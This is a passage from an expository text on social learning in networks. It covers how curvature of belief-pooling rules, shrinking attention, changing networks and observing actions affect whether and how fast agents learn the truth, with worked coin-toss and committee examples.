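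κ = −(∂eⱼ / ∂ log xₗ) / (eⱼ eₗ).

Curvature measures how much influence j loses when l becomes more confident in the state. Under the log-linear rule, influence equals the fixed weight, so the curvature is 0. Under averaging with equal weights, if Ana's belief in A is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, Ana's influence on the pooled belief in A is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. It falls to 0.5 if Ben's belief rises to 0.9. Averaging has curvature 1 everywhere. Oukaci and colleagues describe positive curvature as a pull towards the neighbours who are most convinced of a hypothesis, and negative curvature as a pull towards those who most doubt it.

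A convenient family of rules covers the whole scale. With weights aⱼ that add up to 1, let

ψ(x) = (Σ aⱼ xⱼ^ξ)^(1/ξ).

The curvature of this rule is ξ for every pair of neighbours and all beliefs. Setting ξ = 1 gives averaging, letting ξ tend to 0 gives the log-linear rule, and setting ξ = −1 gives the *harmonic rule*, which takes the harmonic mean of the beliefs in each state. The table lists Ana's pooled belief in A when she and Ben have equal weights and Ben's belief is 0.5.

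| Rule | Curvature | Ana starts at 0.9 | Ana starts at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −3 | −3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Log-linear | 0 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ξ = 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Negative curvature gives Ana's confidence more weight because she is the one who doubts B. With ξ = −3, the number for B stays close to her low belief in it, so the pooled odds on A are high.

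Molavi and colleagues prove that agents who use unanimous, weakly separable rules that don't change over time all learn the truth with probability 1 if all curvatures lie between −1 and 1. The harmonic and linear rules are the two ends of this interval. If curvatures are below −1, all agents mislearn with positive probability for some networks and signals. If curvatures are above 1, agents learn with probability zero for some networks and signals.

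### Why the safe interval runs from −1 to 1

A rule ψ of degree 1 whose curvature stays between −1 and 1 always gives a number between a weighted harmonic mean and the arithmetic mean with the same weights. Curvature of at most 1 makes ψ concave, so ψ never rises above its tangent plane. At the point where all beliefs are equal, that plane is the weighted arithmetic mean, which is therefore an upper bound on ψ. Curvature of at least −1 makes 1/ψ(1/x₁, …, 1/xₙ) concave, so the same argument shows that this function never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and hence that ψ is never below the harmonic mean.

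The learning proof uses these bounds to track the reciprocal of each agent's belief in the true state. Because ψ is at least the harmonic mean, its reciprocal for the true state is at most a weighted average of the neighbours' reciprocals. ψ is also at most the arithmetic mean, so its values across all the states sum to at most 1, and normalizing them never lowers the belief in the true state. A new signal leaves the expected reciprocal unchanged, because the reciprocal is 1 plus the odds of the false states to the true one, and these odds are a martingale under Bayes' rule.

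The influence-weighted sum of these reciprocals is therefore a *supermartingale*, a sequence whose expected next value is at most its current value. The sum is positive, so it converges. This means no agent's belief in the truth can approach zero, because its reciprocal would then grow without limit. The rest of the proof is much like the one for averaging, and shows that forecasts become correct and agents rule out the false states.

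### How strong curvature reverses the drift

Molavi and colleagues construct their examples of failed learning using a group in which everyone hears everyone, all use the same rule, and only one member has informative signals. Ana and Ben are such a group if only Ana tosses the coin and both give equal weight to her belief and his. Their pooled beliefs are then always the same, so we only need to work out how far each toss moves them.

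Suppose ξ = −3 and both Ana and Ben are almost certain of B, although A is true. A head raises Ana's tiny belief in A by a factor of 7/3, but the pooled belief in A is weighted towards the lower of the two beliefs, which is now Ben's, so their common log-odds of A rise by only 0.206. A tail makes Ana's belief the lower one, and the log-odds fall by 0.642. Although heads are more common, the average change per toss is 0.7 × 0.206 − 0.3 × 0.642 = −0.048. Under the log-linear rule, it would be +0.169.

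Whenever their common belief in A is below about 0.10, their log-odds behave like a random walk with a downward drift. Five tails at the start are enough to bring their belief that low. The walk then has a positive chance of never coming back up, in which case both become certain of B.

With ξ = 3, the problem arises instead when both are almost certain of A. The pooled belief in B is then closer to the higher of their two beliefs in B, which is Ana's after a tail and Ben's after a head, although Ben has seen nothing. The steps are again +0.206 for a head and −0.642 for a tail, so the group moves away from the truth on average whenever its belief in A is above about 0.87. To become certain of A, their log-odds would have to grow without limit even though each toss lowered them on average, which the law of large numbers rules out. They therefore never learn the truth, however many tosses Ana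 sees.

Both examples use the same formula. Let r be the likelihood ratio of the toss in favour of A, a the informed agent's weight, and k the size of ξ without its sign. Near the dangerous end, the common log-odds change by

−(1/k) log(1 − a + a r^(−k)).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of this change is at least −(1/k) log(1 − a + a × average of r^(−k)). When k = 1, the average of r^(−k) is 1, since it is the expected likelihood ratio of the false state to the true one. The bound is then zero, so the drift cannot point away from the truth. When k is above 1, the average of r^(−k) exceeds 1 (it is 3.9 for the coin with k = 3), so the bound is negative and no longer rules out drift away from the truth. The martingale proof failed for a lone agent who overreacts to her signals because this same average exceeds 1.

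Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Molavi and colleagues show that the drift reverses if the signals are weak enough and the informed agent's weight is below 1 − 1/k, which is 2/3 when k = 3. If Ana and Ben both gave Ana's belief a weight of 0.9, then at the same point the coin would move them towards the truth by an average of 0.168 per toss. Strong curvature can block learning when people with little information make up a large part of the pool.

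### When people stop listening

The results so far assume that agents keep paying attention to one another. Suppose instead that the weight on neighbours shrinks over time in proportion to a sequence λₜ. Each neighbour must get at least a fixed fraction of λₜ, and all neighbours together at most another fixed fraction. Molavi and colleagues prove that, under both the linear and the log-linear rule, unanimous agents learn the truth if tλₜ grows without limit, which means the weight on neighbours falls more slowly than 1/t.

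An agent who can learn only from others needs some such condition. Suppose Ben uses the log-linear rule, has no informative signals, and gives Ana's belief a weight of 1/(t + 1)³ after t tosses. Her log-odds are then at most 0.847t in size, so Ben's never exceed 0.375, which is 0.847 times the sum of t/(t + 1)³ over all t. Even if every toss were a head, his belief in A would stay below 0.6. Ana's evidence keeps growing, but the weight Ben gives it shrinks so much faster that its total effect on his log-odds is finite.

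When news has farther to travel, a slower decline in attention can block learning. The *diameter* δ of a network is the number of steps between the two agents who are farthest apart. Molavi and colleagues prove that if attention falls as 1/t^α with α greater than 1 + 1/δ, there are signals with which some log-linear learners remain uncertain forever. This critical exponent, 1 + 1/δ, is 2 for Ana and Ben, whose network has diameter 1, and 4/3 for the four phone owners, whose network has diameter 3.

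The proof treats λₜ as the probability that a conversation takes place in period t. A signal from period τ can cross the network only if at least δ conversations follow it. For large τ, that probability is roughly proportional to τ^(−δ(α−1)). The sum of these probabilities over all periods is finite when δ(α − 1) is greater than 1, so only a limited amount of evidence ever crosses the network.

Neither result covers exponents between 1 and 1 + 1/δ. When everyone hears everyone and gives all the others the same weight, agents still learn for exponents between 1 and 2, though more slowly. But no exponent above 1 guarantees learning in every network, because the critical value, 1 + 1/δ, falls toward 1 as the network's diameter δ grows.

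### Rules that change over time

The 2018 theorem on curvature lets each agent have her own rule, as long as she never changes it, while the theorems on shrinking attention cover only averaging and the log-linear rule. In October 2026, Oukaci and colleagues combined the two. They proved that agents with different and changing rules all learn the truth with probability 1 under these assumptions:

- Every rule is smooth, has degree 1 and curvature between −1 and 1, increases with the belief of each neighbour, and ignores everyone else.
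- The network is fixed and strongly connected, and attention to neighbours falls more slowly than 1/t.
- Signals meet the conditions of the 2012 theorem and are also independent across agents.
- Every agent starts with a positive belief in every state.

The proof again tracks the weighted sum of reciprocals, now with influence weights that change from period to period. Every permitted rule lies between the harmonic and arithmetic means, so the same inequality holds in each period, whichever rules the agents use. Switching rules therefore cannot undo earlier progress.

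Oukaci and colleagues also point to a gap in the 2018 proof for averaging with changing weights. One step treats the lower bound on an agent's belief in the truth as a constant, although it depends on which signals arrive. The new proof avoids this by keeping the belief itself inside the expected value, so the earlier conclusion still holds.

They simulate a committee of six that must decide whether a project is viable, will fail for technical reasons, or will fail on cost. Two engineers can detect technical failure but have no information about cost, and two economists are in the opposite position. Two managers receive only weak evidence about either. At first the engineers pool with the harmonic rule, the economists with the log-linear rule, and the managers by averaging. In some runs, all six switch to the harmonic rule at a meeting in period 10. Over 300 runs, the average belief in the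 truth rises from one third towards 1, with and without the meeting.

The theorem assumes that signals are independent across agents. This is a strong assumption, since coworkers often read the same reports, but the proof uses it only once, and Oukaci and colleagues believe that the theorem holds without it. The requirement that the sequence of rules be fixed in advance is a harder limit. An agent's influence can depend on current beliefs through the curvature of the rule, and her trust in others can decline on a preset schedule. But if Ana stops listening to Ben because his reports have contradicted her own signals, her rule depends on what she has seen, and the theorem does not apply.

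### Networks that change at random

The people an agent listens to may also change. Parasnis and colleagues argue that real networks rarely stay connected or reconnect on a regular schedule, because links fail at random and people go through long phases of distrust, relying mainly on their own observations. Their theorem for averaging therefore requires only that each agent's influence stay above a fixed level on average.

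The words "on average" matter. Suppose that in even weeks Ben gives Ana half his weight while she ignores him, and in odd weeks they swap roles. The network is not strongly connected in any single week, but information flows both ways over any two consecutive weeks. Each person's influence alternates between 2/3 and 1/3, and is higher in the weeks when the other person listens.

Now suppose Ana draws lots in each odd week to decide whether to adopt Ben's belief completely or ignore him. There will be stretches of every length in which she always ignores him. Ben still moves halfway towards her belief every other week, so by the end of a long stretch he keeps almost nothing of the belief he started it with. But the average weight she gives him in odd weeks is still one half, so his influence, calculated from average weights, is unchanged. If Ana's tosses are informative, both learn the truth.

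The theorem also requires well-connected stretches to keep recurring, but they may become rarer. It is enough that their lengths are bounded and their probabilities add up to infinity. If the chance of a well-connected stretch in the k-th month is 1/k, there will almost surely be infinitely many of them. If it is 1/k², the expected number is about 1.64, and the group eventually stops having them.

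For their wider range of pooling rules, Oukaci and colleagues list changing neighbourhoods among the problems still to be solved.

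## How fast false beliefs die out

The learning theorems guarantee that belief in every false state tends to zero, but not how quickly. The standard measure of speed is the *learning rate*, which is the limit of

−(1/t) log μᵢₜ(θ)

as t grows, where θ is a false state. A rate of 0.17, for example, means that in the long run belief in θ shrinks by a factor of e^−0.17, or 0.84, per period, so it takes about 14 periods to fall to a tenth of its value. Each false state has its own rate. An agent's total doubt about the truth falls at the lowest of these rates, because the belief that fades most slowly eventually makes up nearly all the remaining doubt.

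The learning rate measures confidence, so it can rise without any gain in accuracy. For example, a lone agent who squares every likelihood ratio doubles her learning rate but is right no more often.

### Relative entropy weighted by centrality

For the log-linear rule with fixed weights, the rate follows almost immediately from the learning proof, in which every agent's log-odds stay within a fixed distance of their influence-weighted sum. That distance becomes negligible after dividing by t. Once an agent is nearly certain of the truth, her log-odds are almost exactly −log μᵢₜ(θ), so her learning rate is the sum's average gain per period,

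Σ vᵢ hᵢ(θ*, θ), with the sum over all agents i.

The rate is therefore the same for everyone. Network theorists call the influence weight vᵢ *eigenvector centrality*, and Lalitha and colleagues call the whole sum the *network divergence*.

Suppose Ana tosses a coin of kind A, Ben gets no informative signals, and both give equal weight to her belief and his. Each has an influence of 1/2, so belief in B falls at a rate of 0.339/2, or about 0.17, for both of them. Alone, Ana's rate would be 0.339 and Ben's would be zero. A Bayesian who saw every signal would also have a rate of 0.339, since Ben's signals add no information.

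If Ben had an equally good coin of his own, the log-linear rate would rise to 0.339 and the Bayesian rate to 0.678, because the Bayesian adds up the evidence that the log-linear agents average. With n such coins and independent tosses, the Bayesian would learn n times as fast as they do. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the agent who is best at ruling out a particular false state would rule it out at least as fast alone. Communication speeds up an agent's learning only about false states that others are better at ruling out.

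### Who should hold the good signals

How fast log-linear learners learn depends on who receives the signals, whereas a Bayesian who sees everything learns equally fast whoever receives them. In the earlier example, where Ana's influence was 1/3 and Ben's was 2/3, the group's rate is 0.113 if Ana has the coin and 0.226 if Ben has it.

Lalitha and colleagues simulate this effect on a five-by-five grid of nodes. Each node gives equal weight to its immediate neighbours, so a node's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours, and the centre has twice the influence of a corner. Only one node receives informative signals. At a corner node, belief in a false state fell fastest when the informed node was at the centre, more slowly when it was in the middle of an edge, and most slowly when it was at another corner.

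The advice to put the best signals at the centre needs qualifying when agents know about different things. Suppose only Ana can rule out a weak battery and only Ben can rule out a bad microphone, each with a relative entropy of 0.339. If Ana has influence 1/3 and Ben 2/3, belief in a weak battery falls at a rate of 0.113 and belief in a bad microphone at 0.226. With equal influence, both fall at 0.17. Equal influence is best here because total doubt falls only as fast as the belief that falls most slowly.

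If the weights change over time, an agent's influence can change too. Molavi and colleagues define her *Kolmogorov centrality* at time t by

vᵢₜ = Σ aⱼᵢₜ vⱼₜ₊₁, with the sum over all agents j, including i,

where aⱼᵢₜ is the weight that agent j gives to agent i's belief at time t. As before, the centralities add up to 1. The formula runs backwards in time: an agent is central today if those who listen to her today will be central tomorrow. Her signals matter little if the people who hear them are about to lose their audience. The learning rate is then the long-run average of the relative entropies, weighted by these centralities. When Ana and Ben took turns listening to each other, their influence alternated between 2/3 and 1/3. If only Ana has a coin, her tosses therefore add 0.226 in some weeks and 0.113 in others, or 0.17 on average.

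Learning remains exponential if attention to neighbours fades more slowly than 1/t. It is slower when everyone hears everyone and attention fades as 1/t^α, with α between 1 and 2. In that case, Molavi and colleagues find that if an agent depends on others for evidence, the logarithm of her doubt falls in proportion to t^(2−α) instead of t. With α = 1.5, it falls in proportion to the square root of t, so reducing her doubt from one in a million to one in a trillion takes about three times as long as reaching one in a million did.

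### Arithmetic against geometric pooling

The rate is harder to find when agents average their beliefs, but the example with equal weights has a simple answer. Suppose Ana and Ben pool their beliefs after each toss and are already nearly certain of A. A head multiplies Ana's tiny belief in B by 3/7 and leaves Ben's alone, so their average falls by a factor of (3/7 + 1)/2 = 0.714. A tail raises it by a factor of (7/3 + 1)/2 = 1.667. The average change in its logarithm is

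0.7 × log 0.714 + 0.3 × log 1.667 = −0.082,

so the learning rate is 0.082, less than half the log-linear rate.

In a general network, each period's signals multiply the agents' tiny beliefs by a random matrix. The order of the matrices matters, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply. In *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) use Kingman's theorem, a counterpart for such products, to prove that averagers also learn exponentially fast and all at the same rate. No general formula for this rate is known, but they derive exact formulas for special cases. In one of these, a central node averages everyone's beliefs, which is equivalent to the example with Ana and Ben.

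They also prove that averaging is never faster than the log-linear rule with the same weights. This is again because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so averaging leaves a higher belief in the false state. In a sufficiently well-connected network, the two rates are equal only if all agents receive exactly the same data.

One stubborn, badly informed person can slow the group's learning much more under averaging than under the log-linear rule. Kayaalp and colleagues show that under averaging, the group's learning rate cannot exceed any agent's own relative entropy minus the log of the weight she gives herself. If Ben has no information and gives himself 99% of his weight, the rate is at most 0.010, however little weight Ana gives him. Under the log-linear rule, Ana can protect the group by giving Ben less weight. If she gives him only 0.1% of hers, his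 influence falls to 1/11 and the group learns at a rate of 0.308.

The learning rate describes only the final approach to certainty. The table compares it with how fast Ana and Ben recover if misleading tosses have made them nearly certain of B. As before, A is true and they use equal weights.

| Pooling rule | Fall in log-belief in B per toss, when nearly certain of A | Rise in log-belief in A per toss, when nearly certain of B |
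|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.082 | 0.257 |
| Log-linear | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Harmonic | 0.257 | 0.082 |

In each row, the two speeds add up to 0.339, Ana's own relative entropy. The harmonic rule is the fastest once the group's beliefs are close to the truth, but the slowest to correct a serious mistake. The learning rate excludes the speeds in the second column because a group that learns eventually stops returning to near-certainty of B.

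### Taking the lowest belief

*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) replaces averaging with taking a minimum. Each agent keeps a private belief, which she updates from her own signals alone using Bayes' rule, and a separate belief that she shares with her neighbours. To update her shared belief in a state, she takes the lowest of her private belief in that state, her own last shared belief, and her neighbours' last shared beliefs. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all states.

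Under this *min rule*, the agent who is best at ruling out a false state determines how fast everyone rejects it in the long run. Her private belief in that state falls at a rate equal to her own relative entropy, and this low value then spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Mitra and colleagues prove that everyone's rate is at least the largest relative entropy in the group. It cannot be higher, because no private belief falls faster and rescaling only raises beliefs. Ana and Ben would therefore both have a rate of 0.339. The network's shape and who receives the good signals no longer affect the long-run rate, as long as the network is strongly connected.

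This rate is strictly better than the log-linear rule's only if some agents are better informed than others, although Mitra and colleagues describe it as a strict improvement on all existing rates. If Ana and Ben have equally good coins, both rules give a rate of 0.339, half that of a Bayesian who sees both coins.

The min rule is also easy to sabotage, because one liar can report a tiny belief in the true state. In a second version of the rule, each agent guards against up to f liars among her neighbours by first discarding the f highest and f lowest beliefs she hears about each state. Honest agents still learn if enough of them are informed and the network has enough routes between them. But the guaranteed rate at which they reject a false state drops to the relative entropy of the least informative honest agent who can rule it out.

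### How soon the long-run rate applies

A limit does not show how far an agent's beliefs may be from it after, say, a hundred signals, but Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe derived bounds for the log-linear rule that do, even in networks that change. As Mitra and colleagues explain, the three choose the weights so that the rate is the simple average of the agents' relative entropies, whatever the network's shape.

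Lalitha and colleagues compare such bounds with their own for fixed networks. Let L be the largest absolute value of any log likelihood ratio. If the network does not pass information around in a fixed cycle, the finite-time bounds imply that, for large t, the probability that an agent's rate up to time t is at least ε too low shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ε²t/(2L²)).

Suppose Ana and Ben use the log-linear rule with equal weights, and consider the probability that belief in B has fallen at no more than half its expected rate of 0.17. Here L is 0.847 and ε is 0.085, so the bound on this probability shrinks tenfold about every 460 tosses. Lalitha and colleagues also derive the exact exponent from the full distribution of the signals. In this example, it shows that the true probability shrinks tenfold about every 100 tosses, so the simpler bound is valid but very loose.

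### A ceiling for every rule, and the effect of curvature

In October 2026, Oukaci and colleagues gave bounds on the speed of learning for agents who use different pooling rules and change them over time. Their general upper bound applies to all the rules covered by their learning theorem. Since each of these rules can be rewritten as a log-linear rule, pooling cannot raise anyone's log-odds above the highest in the group. The highest log-odds can therefore grow in each period by at most the largest log likelihood ratio that any agent has just received, and the upper bound is the average of this largest ratio.

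If only Ana has a coin, the largest value is 0.847 after a head. After a tail it is 0, which comes from Ben's signal. The ceiling is then 0.7 × 0.847 = 0.593, well above the 0.339 that a Bayesian could reach. Oukaci and colleagues could not prove that their ceiling is tight, and suspect it can be lowered. The ceiling matters more in large groups. With ten equally good coins, a Bayesian who sees every toss has a rate of 3.39, but the ceiling is just under 0.847, and adding more coins cannot raise it above 0.847.

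Their other bounds depend on curvature. Let b be the long-run average of −log(1 − w), where w is an upper limit on the total weight that any agent gives to others. For the family of rules that runs from the harmonic rule (curvature −1) through the log-linear rule (0) to averaging (1):

- If every agent's curvature lies between −1 and −c, everyone's rate is at least the largest relative entropy in the group minus b/c.
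- If every agent's curvature lies between c and 1, everyone's rate is at most the smallest relative entropy in the group plus b/c.

The reason is clearest for the two extreme rules, harmonic and arithmetic averaging. A weighted harmonic mean never exceeds any of its terms divided by that term's weight, so an agent's belief in a false state cannot stay far above a well-informed neighbour's. Under arithmetic averaging, a badly informed neighbour keeps the agent's belief in a false state from falling far below their own, because the mean is always at least as large as any term multiplied by its weight.

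Suppose Ana and Ben each give 10% of their weight to the other and only Ana has a coin. Then b is 0.105, and the rate is at least 0.234 under the harmonic rule, at most 0.105 under averaging, and 0.17 under the log-linear rule. If they give each other half their weight, b is 0.69 and the harmonic rule's lower bound falls below zero, although its actual rate is 0.257. The bound is useful only when people rely mainly on themselves.

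If attention to others fades to zero, but more slowly than 1/t, b is zero. With negative curvature, everyone then learns at least as fast as the best-informed agent would alone. The log-linear rate remains a weighted average. With positive curvature, nobody learns faster than the worst-informed agent would alone, so one agent who cannot rule out a false state makes everyone's learning slower than exponential. Even slight curvature has this effect in the limit, but the effect may take very long to appear because the correction b/c is large while attention is still fading.

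### The committee of six

Oukaci and colleagues simulate a committee whose project is in fact viable, and their simulation shows how much these differences can matter. In each period, every member receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, with the following probabilities.

| | Two engineers | Two economists | Two managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable signal if the project is viable | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
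| If it will fail for technical reasons | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| If it will fail on cost | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Relative entropy against technical failure | 0.339 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Relative entropy against failure on cost | 0 | 0.339 | 0.020 |
| Rule in the mixed committee | Harmonic | Log-linear | Averaging |

Each of the six members hears all the others. At first, each gives all six beliefs about equal weight, but the weight on the others' beliefs falls as t^−0.3, and by period 10 each member gives 57% of the weight to their own belief. Oukaci and colleagues compare four scenarios, with 300 runs of each. The members start with either the mixed rules in the table or the log-linear rule for everyone, and each starting point is tested with and without the switch to the harmonic rule at the meeting in period 10.

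The meeting speeds up learning without adding evidence, and the gap in remaining doubt keeps growing afterwards. The formulas explain why. Under the log-linear rule, all members have equal influence, so each false belief falls at a rate equal to the average of the six relative entropies, about 0.12. Under the harmonic rule, the guaranteed rate is 0.339, because everyone follows the engineers on technical failure and the economists on cost. The rules members used before the meeting make almost no difference after it.

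Without a meeting, the mixed committee's average doubt falls faster than the log-linear committee's. Oukaci and colleagues attribute this to the engineers' harmonic rule. The managers eventually lose this advantage because they average beliefs and rely increasingly on their own. Their long-run rate is at most 0.020, compared with 0.12 in the log-linear committee. Their attention to others fades so slowly, however, that the bound guarantees this reversal only after several thousand periods.

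### When agents see actions instead of beliefs

In all these models, agents observe each other's exact beliefs. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) studies people who meet repeatedly and keep receiving private signals, but see only what their neighbours did in the previous period. Each state has one correct action, which differs from state to state. Brandl measures the speed of learning by how fast the probability of choosing a wrong action falls.

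The probability of choosing the wrong state falls at a different rate from the belief in that state. In a typical run, Ana, a lone Bayesian, sees her belief in B fall at a rate of 0.339 per toss. But she chooses wrongly only if tails are at least about as common as heads, and the probability of such a run falls at a rate of only 0.087. The log-linear rule looks better when judged by error probability. If ten agents with equal influence each have a coin, their log-odds are roughly one tenth of those of a Bayesian who sees all ten coins. They are much less confident than she is, but they favour the same state except in close cases, so their error probability falls at the same rate as hers, 0.87, which is ten times Ana's rate.

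People who see only actions cannot all gain in this way. Brandl proves that the slowest learner's rate cannot exceed the largest relative entropy in the group for the pair of states that are hardest to distinguish. This limit holds for any number of agents, any network and any strategies. For Ana's coin, it is 0.339. In Brandl's example, each signal is right with probability 0.75, so a lone agent's rate is 0.144 and the limit is 0.549. Four people who see each other's signals therefore learn faster than the slowest member of a group of any size that sees only actions.

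The limit comes from a conflict between acting correctly and informing others. Suppose everyone has settled on the action that is right in state A. If A is true, they can make mistakes very rare only by sticking with this action even when their own signals point strongly to B. But the same signals could also have occurred if B were true. People would then be so reluctant to deviate that, with positive probability, they would all repeat the wrong action forever and never learn the truth.

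Some agents can beat the limit if others give up their own learning. For example, half the group can always act on their latest signal, so that everyone else can infer it, but then that half never learns. Brandl also shows that every member of a large group can get close to the limit if their signals are independent and equally informative. When everyone sees everyone else's actions, they can do this by each following their own signals when those are decisive and otherwise copying the most popular action of the previous period. Self-interested people would not keep to this plan, because each could do better by always copying the majority.

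Huang, Strack and Tamuz showed that rational agents who discount future payoffs all learn at the same rate in any equilibrium on a strongly connected network. Brandl uses this result to extend a limit on the slowest agent's learning rate to every agent. Unlike the limit in Huang, Strack and Tamuz's earlier work, Brandl's does not require signals to be independent across agents. If signals are independent and agents also see their neighbours' signals, the limit rises in proportion to the size of the largest neighbourhood, but it still does not grow with the total population.

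The barrier to faster learning disappears if each state has two equally good actions and signals are binary, because agents can then reveal their signals by which of the two they choose, without lowering their payoff. When actions can't encode signals this way, it remains unknown whether there is any equilibrium in which every agent learns faster than she would alone.

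## Comparison with one-signal averaging and with full Bayesian inference

If each agent receives only one private signal, agents who average beliefs still come to agree, but they may agree on something false, and a finite group cannot become certain of the truth. If signals continue, both averagers and agents who apply Bayes' rule to everything they hear learn the truth. Bayesians make better use of the evidence before their beliefs converge, but they need to know a great deal about one another, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

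### One signal each

If xᵢₜ is agent i's opinion after t rounds of DeGroot averaging, her next opinion is

xᵢₜ₊₁ = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼₜ, with the sum over herself and her neighbours.

Suppose the network is strongly connected and everyone gives some weight to her own opinion. Each new opinion is an average of old ones, so the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. In a group of n people, n − 1 rounds are enough for each person's opinion to include at least a fixed share of everyone else's earlier opinion. Every n − 1 rounds therefore narrow the gap between the highest and lowest opinions by at least a fixed proportion, so the gap tends to zero.

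The influence weights vᵢ, which helped to prove that averagers learn, also identify the opinion on which the group settles. Averaging leaves the influence-weighted sum of opinions unchanged. That sum is Σ vᵢ xᵢ₀ at the start and equals the common opinion at the end, so

consensus = Σ vᵢ xᵢ₀.

Suppose a hundred people want to know how long a phone's battery lasts, and each has timed it once. The timings are independent and right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. In a balanced network, where the weights each person receives (including her own) add up to 1, everyone has an influence of 1/100, so the consensus is the plain average of the timings, with a standard deviation of 0.4 hours.

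Suppose the network is a star with Dora at its centre. Everyone gives half her weight to herself. The other 99 give their remaining half to Dora, who divides hers equally among them. Dora's influence v satisfies v = 0.5v + 0.5(1 − v), so it is 1/2 however many people there are. The standard deviation of the consensus is 2.01 hours, five times as large as in the balanced network. With ten thousand people, it would fall to 0.04 hours in the balanced network but stay at 2 hours in the star, because half of Dora's error always remains.

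Golub and Jackson's condition for a large crowd's consensus to approach the truth is that the largest influence weight tends to zero as the crowd grows. If the initial opinions are independent and each has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ² Σ vᵢ², where vᵢ is person i's influence weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, so the variance tends to zero exactly when the largest weight does.

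Equal weighting does not guarantee that each person's influence tends to zero as the group grows. If links run both ways and people weight themselves and all their neighbours equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people she hears, including herself. Everyone's influence then tends to zero if nobody has more than, say, twenty neighbours. But in a star network the person at the centre hears everyone, and her influence tends to one third.

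A crowd that averages beliefs can also be right without being confident. Suppose each person starts from even odds and tosses a coin of kind A once, so that her belief in A becomes 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails. A large balanced crowd settles at about 0.58. This favours the right state, but a Bayesian who saw all the tosses would be almost certain of it. In the star, the consensus favours the wrong state whenever Dora tosses tails, which happens 30% of the time, so the crowd is no more reliable than one person with one toss.

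### Averaging over time as well as over people

If each member of a finite group receives only one signal, the group has limited evidence, however well it pools those signals. For example, four tosses of Ana's coin include more tails than heads about 8% of the time. DeGroot's averagers can therefore learn the truth only if the number of people grows without limit. If signals keep arriving, a group of fixed size can also become certain, because each member's evidence keeps growing.

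Continuing signals also make up for unequal influence. Suppose all hundred people in Dora's star toss their own coins every week and follow the log-linear rule. Their influence-weighted log-odds rise by an average of 0.339 a week, with a standard deviation of 0.39 in the first week. After a hundred weeks, the average total is 33.9 and the standard deviation is only 3.9. Dora's tosses still count for half of the total, but her good and bad luck largely cancel out. The standard deviation would be lower in the balanced network, at 0.78, but the star's is still too small to matter against an average of 33.9.

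The same happens if Dora is badly informed. Suppose she starts with a 1% belief in A and never receives an informative signal. If everyone else tosses once and the group averages beliefs, the group settles permanently on a belief in A of about 0.3. If the others toss every week and everyone uses the log-linear rule, Dora's prior lowers the weighted log-odds by 2.3, but the others' tosses raise them by an average of 0.17 a week, so the group makes up for her prior in about fourteen weeks.

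Jadbabaie and colleagues regard this tolerance of unequal influence as the crucial difference between their results and those of Golub and Jackson.

### Bayesians in a network

Jadbabaie and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents who use Bayes' rule on their neighbours' beliefs as well as on their own signals. All of them learn the true state with probability 1 under three conditions:

- The network is strongly connected.
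- The agents share a common prior that gives every state a positive probability.
- No two states are observationally equivalent for all agents at once.

In the basic version, the agents know the whole network and the distribution of everyone's signals. The theorem still holds if they are unsure of both but have prior probabilities for them.

The earlier phone example illustrates the proof. The phone may be good, have a weak battery or have a bad microphone. Ana can detect only a weak battery and Ben only a bad microphone. By the law of large numbers, Ana's own signals eventually settle whether the battery is weak, so her belief in "weak battery" tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Ben's reports cannot change this, because a Bayesian remains certain of anything that part of her evidence has already settled.

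Anyone who hears Ana's beliefs sees her belief in "weak battery" approach 0 or 1. The listener therefore learns in the long run whether the battery is weak, and her own belief must tend to the same limit. Her neighbours learn the answer from her, and so on around the network. Ben's evidence about the microphone spreads in the same way, until everyone can identify the state.

In this proof, knowledge passes from each agent to those who listen to her, as evidence does. The last step of the proof for averaging goes the other way, from listeners to the agents they listen to.

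The two theorems differ most in their assumptions about priors. With averaging, only one person needs to think the truth is possible, as when Carla's 1% belief in "good" spread to the others. With Bayesian inference, everyone must think it possible from the start, because Carla's prior is not evidence about the phone and gives the others no reason to reconsider. The Bayesians' common prior also lets them work out what evidence lies behind one another's beliefs.

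Both theorems assume that people report their beliefs truthfully. Luo and Wolitzky's *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) studies Bayesians who each receive one signal, see only each other's actions and care about their future payoffs. In its basic model, with two states, two signals and two actions, a large group of patient people has equilibria in which almost everyone's information becomes known, and others in which people do hardly better than they would alone.

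### Subtracting what has already been counted

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a coin of the same unknown kind, A or B. They start from even odds and each toss their coin once a week. Before each toss, they learn each other's belief from the week before. Let xₜ and yₜ be Ana's and Ben's log-odds on A after week t, and let aₜ be the log likelihood ratio of Ana's toss in week t.

After the first week, Ana's and Ben's beliefs reflect one toss each. The tosses are independent given the state, so in the second week Ana adds up the log-odds: x₂ = x₁ + y₁ + a₂. Ben does the same. In the third week, simple addition would be wrong, because x₂ and y₂ both contain the two tosses of the first week. Ana therefore subtracts one copy:

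x₃ = (x₂ + y₂) − (x₁ + y₁) + a₃.

In the fourth week, the correction itself needs correcting:

x₄ = (x₃ + y₃) − (x₂ + y₂) + (x₁ + y₁) + a₄.

The signs keep alternating in later weeks. If the first four tosses are all heads, Ana and Ben each have a belief of 0.927 after two weeks, based on three heads. The table compares what Ana might believe after hearing Ben's report but before her third toss.

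| How Ana uses Ben's report | Heads counted | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Averages beliefs or log-odds | 3 | 0.927 |
| Uses Bayes' rule | 4 | 0.967 |
| Multiplies his odds by hers | 6 | 0.994 |

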